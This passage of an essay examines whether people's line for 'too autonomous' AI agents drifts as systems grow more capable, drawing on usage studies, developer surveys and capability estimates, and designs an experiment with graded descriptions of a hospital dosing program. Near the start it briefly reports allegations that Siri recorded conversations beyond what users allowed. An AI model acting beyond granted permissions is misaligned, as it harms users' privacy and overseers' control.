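| People judge by range and rank | Earlier, near the newest system | More of them become acceptable as the range grows |
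| A new verdict spreads backward | No prediction | The nearest become too autonomous |

### Where AI systems differ from colour patches

In a forced march, people must give a verdict at every step, but an AI system can gain autonomy without anyone judging it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents with AI agents by type. In one type, a permission stays in force after the conditions for it have changed. Of 44 such cases, 28 involved agents with more autonomy. The paper's example is Apple's voice assistant Siri, which users had allowed to respond to "Hey Siri". People later alleged that it had also recorded other conversations and passed data to advertisers. Apple settled for $95 million without admitting liability. In such a case, nobody has judged the wider recording, so no earlier verdict on it can persist.

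Where people do judge, months may pass between verdicts. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, added Claude Sonnet 3.7 to its public chart in April 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in December. A person who judged these models four months apart would probably not remember the earlier one well enough to compare them directly, so her last verdict should have little influence on the next. An organisation that keeps its decisions on file could be influenced by them for much longer.

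The steps between systems may also be too large for tolerance to apply. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. The estimates are 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a series of fifteen cases rising from 60 to 320 minutes by equal ratios, each case would be about 13 per cent longer than the last. GPT-5 would be at about position 12, so going from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 would cover almost eleven steps, and going from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 a little over three. Two models that METR places between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 at 101 minutes and o3 at 121, would fill positions 5 and 7.

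The estimates are also rough. The interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from 170 to 729. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it corrected a calculation error in March 2026, after publishing these figures. Since May, METR has also warned there that measurements above 16 hours, three times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, are unreliable with the current tasks.

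More importantly, these numbers do not measure autonomy. METR says a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On this scale, a very capable model that must ask before every action is less autonomous than a weak one that nobody supervises.

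The autonomy people grant AI systems may rise more smoothly than the systems' capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. That is about 4 per cent a week, with no jumps when new models came out. Weekly steps of that size would make a good sorites series, but the figure is drawn from all users, so no single person would have watched it grow.

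A sorites series also needs a single dimension that settles whether the word applies, and autonomy has several. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects rival scales. On one, a system that can do a single automated task has "restricted" autonomy and one that can do a range of tasks has "partial" autonomy. A program that files expense claims with nobody checking would come near the bottom of that scale and at the top of the one by Feng and colleagues. Two people could put the same products in different orders, so "rising order" would have no agreed meaning.

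How much autonomy people want also depends on what is at stake. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) studied what people want from assistants in cars. People preferred more autonomy for functions that they rated lower on safety risk, social risk and threat to privacy, and higher on the ability to make driving safer. So a person who objects to system 9 after accepting system 8 may be reacting to what system 9 is for.

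Finally, the people judging the systems change over time. A new member of a regulator's staff never judged the old systems, so she has no earlier verdicts of her own to stick to. On the range rule, she would draw her first line to suit the systems on the market when she arrives. If system 10 is the newest at that time, she accepts system 5 from the start, without knowing that her predecessor objected to it.

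### What users allow as they gain experience

Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rose gradually to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. This is the best field evidence so far that tolerance of autonomy grows with exposure, although it comes from the company that sells the product and mostly concerns software.

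The share of users who turn approvals off could rise with experience even if no one became more tolerant. Suppose that, of 100 new users, 20 always turn approvals off and 80 never do. If all of the 20 but only 30 of the 80 carry on to 750 sessions, the share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may also come from people who wanted fewer approvals from the start and took a while to change the settings.

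Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human help. Either way, a user who approves nothing in advance but interrupts more often has not clearly moved her line for "too autonomous". She may have decided that approving every step was a poor way to keep control.

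Researchers have asked about the line more directly in surveys. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. Three AI models placed each of 1,535 answers on a five-level scale, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74 per cent of the answers, developers accepted at most an AI that needs human approval before its work takes effect. In another 10 per cent, they accepted an AI that goes ahead unless someone stops it, and in 16 per cent, they accepted one that works with almost no human involvement.

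Developers with more experience of AI tools accepted more autonomy. One standard deviation more experience was associated with 1.29 times the odds of going beyond required approval, which would raise the share from 26 to roughly 31 per cent. Years of software development experience made no detectable difference. Because the survey took place only once, it cannot show whether using AI made people more willing to give it autonomy or whether willing people used it more.

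The line also depended heavily on the task. Compared with writing code, the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were about a third as high for work such as mentoring and communication, and about two thirds higher for testing and security. Most developers therefore have a different line for "too autonomous" for each kind of work, so a product that moves from one kind to another can cross a line without becoming more autonomous.

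To see whether people's line moves, researchers must question the same people repeatedly. In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt describes a panel of Americans who answered six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Each time they reported how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI systems make decisions. Ehrhardt planned to test whether a change in a person's trust predicts what they will delegate later, and whether losses of trust matter more than gains. The conference abstract gives no results.

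The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434. If people who disliked AI were more likely to drop out, the panel's average willingness would rise even if nobody's willingness changed, as in the example with the 100 new users. Ehrhardt compares each person with her own average, which avoids much of this problem but cannot show how the people who left would have changed.

### Why growing acceptance may be learning

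A user who has watched an agent work has evidence that a participant looking at colour patches never gets. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of sessions or in 10 per cent, and then sees 30 sessions without one. The odds in favour of the safer rate become

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{30}\approx 17$$

She should now be about 95 per cent sure that the agent is the safer kind. Because she has better grounds for her belief about what the agent will do, she could stop approving every action without changing her standard for "too autonomous".

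Some studies fit this account. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people worked repeatedly with a system that could draft emails for them. Their comfort with letting it do so rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 on a seven-point scale, and they said they became more comfortable delegating as its behaviour became more predictable. Inside Anthropic, employees intervened less in Claude Code's work as it came to need less intervention. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

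Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction set off about five actions by Claude when the user appeared to be a novice at the task, and twelve when the user appeared to be an expert. Experts' sessions also ended in confirmed success about twice as often. This suggests that people give an agent more autonomy when they know the task well enough to direct it. However, a language model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and a precise instruction may set off more actions because it covers more work.

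A user's acceptance can rise further than what they have learned justifies, because evidence about one level of autonomy is only a partial reason to accept the next. Thirty sessions in which the user approved every action show that the agent's individual proposals were good, but they show much less about long chains of actions. If an agent makes a mistake in one action out of 100, independently each time, a chain of ten actions contains at least one mistake about 10 per cent of the time, and a chain of 100 does about 63 per cent of the time.

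What people learn may also depend on the order of the evidence. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* compared automation that became more reliable with automation that became less reliable. From earlier results, it predicted that trust would fall in both groups, because people who first meet an unreliable system may never come to trust it. If that holds for AI agents, people who remember clumsy early versions would distrust better ones and draw the line for "too autonomous" early, and a lasting first impression would move the line later only if it was good.

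Researchers can tell learning from a shifting standard by looking at what happens after a failure. If acceptance rose because of evidence, it should fall when the agent does harm, and fall most for similar tasks. There is no reason to expect this if acceptance rose only because each system resembled the last. A cleaner method is to remove the evidence by asking people to judge descriptions of systems they have never used.

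### A test with fifteen descriptions

Such an experiment needs a series of cases that differ only in autonomy. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) has concrete examples of the two ends. At one end, an agent wrote messages but needed the participant's approval before sending each one. At the other, it sent everything itself and the participant could only watch. The new experiment could use similar ends and fill in the steps between them.

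Messages are a poor choice of subject, though, because the last description must be clearly "too autonomous", and 16 per cent of the answers at Microsoft accepted full automation. In *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI*, which covers writing clinical records, only 30 to 35 per cent of clinicians rated high automation as probably or definitely unsafe. A subject with higher stakes would work better, such as a hospital program that adjusts the doses of fourteen common medicines. In description 1, a doctor approves every change. Each further description allows the program to change one more medicine without approval, until it changes all fourteen in description 15.

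The descriptions should name the medicines rather than count them, since people who see "seven of fourteen" may draw the line at half for convenience. The medicines should be about equally dangerous, so that the steps are similar in size. Every description should give the same error rate, so that participants don't infer that a program with more freedom makes fewer errors. For each description, participants answer yes or no to "Is this program too autonomous?"

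One group judges the descriptions in rising order, one in falling order and one in random order. Three more groups do the same with descriptions 1 and 15 always in view. As with colours, keeping the ends visible would help to show whether an early switch comes from comparison with recent items or from a description that no longer fits. Each person makes only one run, because practice changed where listeners switched between "say" and "stay", and because people live through the history of AI only once.

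The number of people needed depends on how much individuals differ. Assume that their boundaries have a standard deviation of 2 steps. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{63}{\delta^2}$$

This gives about 63 people per group for a shift of one step and about 251 for half a step. The colour experiments can help us judge which shift is more realistic, but they compared rising with falling order, while the claim about AI compares rising with random order. If each direction contributes half of the difference, the shift to detect is half as large as in those experiments, and the groups must be four times as big.

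| Difference to detect | Size in steps | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Rising against random, one step | 1.00 | 63 |
| Rising against random, half a step | 0.50 | 251 |
| Rising against falling, as with one colour word | 0.98 | 65 |
| Rising against random, half of that | 0.49 | 262 |
| Rising against falling, as with two colour names | 0.56 | 200 |
| Rising against random, half of that | 0.28 | 801 |

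Six groups of 63 make 378 people, and six of 251 make 1,506. To show that visible ends remove a shift of one step, the researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own error, which doubles the requirement to about 126 people per group. The assumed spread is a guess, and it covers only lasting differences between people. The invented judge, whose answers follow a curve with *s* equal to 1, would also switch at places that vary by about one and a half steps from run to run. Allowing for that variation means recruiting about 50% more people.

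The scoring method matters as much as the sample size. The invented judge treats each description separately, so she will sometimes object to an early one by chance. Placing her boundary halfway between her first objection and the description before it would therefore put it about 0.8 of a step too low on average, a bias larger than the effect in the smallest colour experiment. It is better to let everyone finish the row and count the systems they accept, which works the same way for all three orders. People who accept all fifteen should stay in the analysis, with their boundary recorded as somewhere beyond the end of the row.

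The reversal therefore needs its own group, whose members judge in rising order until their first "yes" and are then taken back by the computer through the descriptions they accepted. With the judge from the colour examples, chance alone would change the verdict on the previous item in about 28 per cent of cases. With 63 people, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 44 per cent or higher. Text is easier to remember than a shade of colour, so people may repeat their earlier "no" to be consistent. Asking "Is this program acceptable?" on the way back would make it harder to repeat the earlier answer by habit.

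A slower version, with one description a week for fifteen weeks, would be closer to real life. People would drop out, and if as many did as in Ehrhardt's panel, the researchers would have to recruit about 146 people to end up with 63 in each group. They also could not control what participants heard about AI in the meantime, but the groups would hear the same news, so a difference between rising and random order would still show an effect of order.
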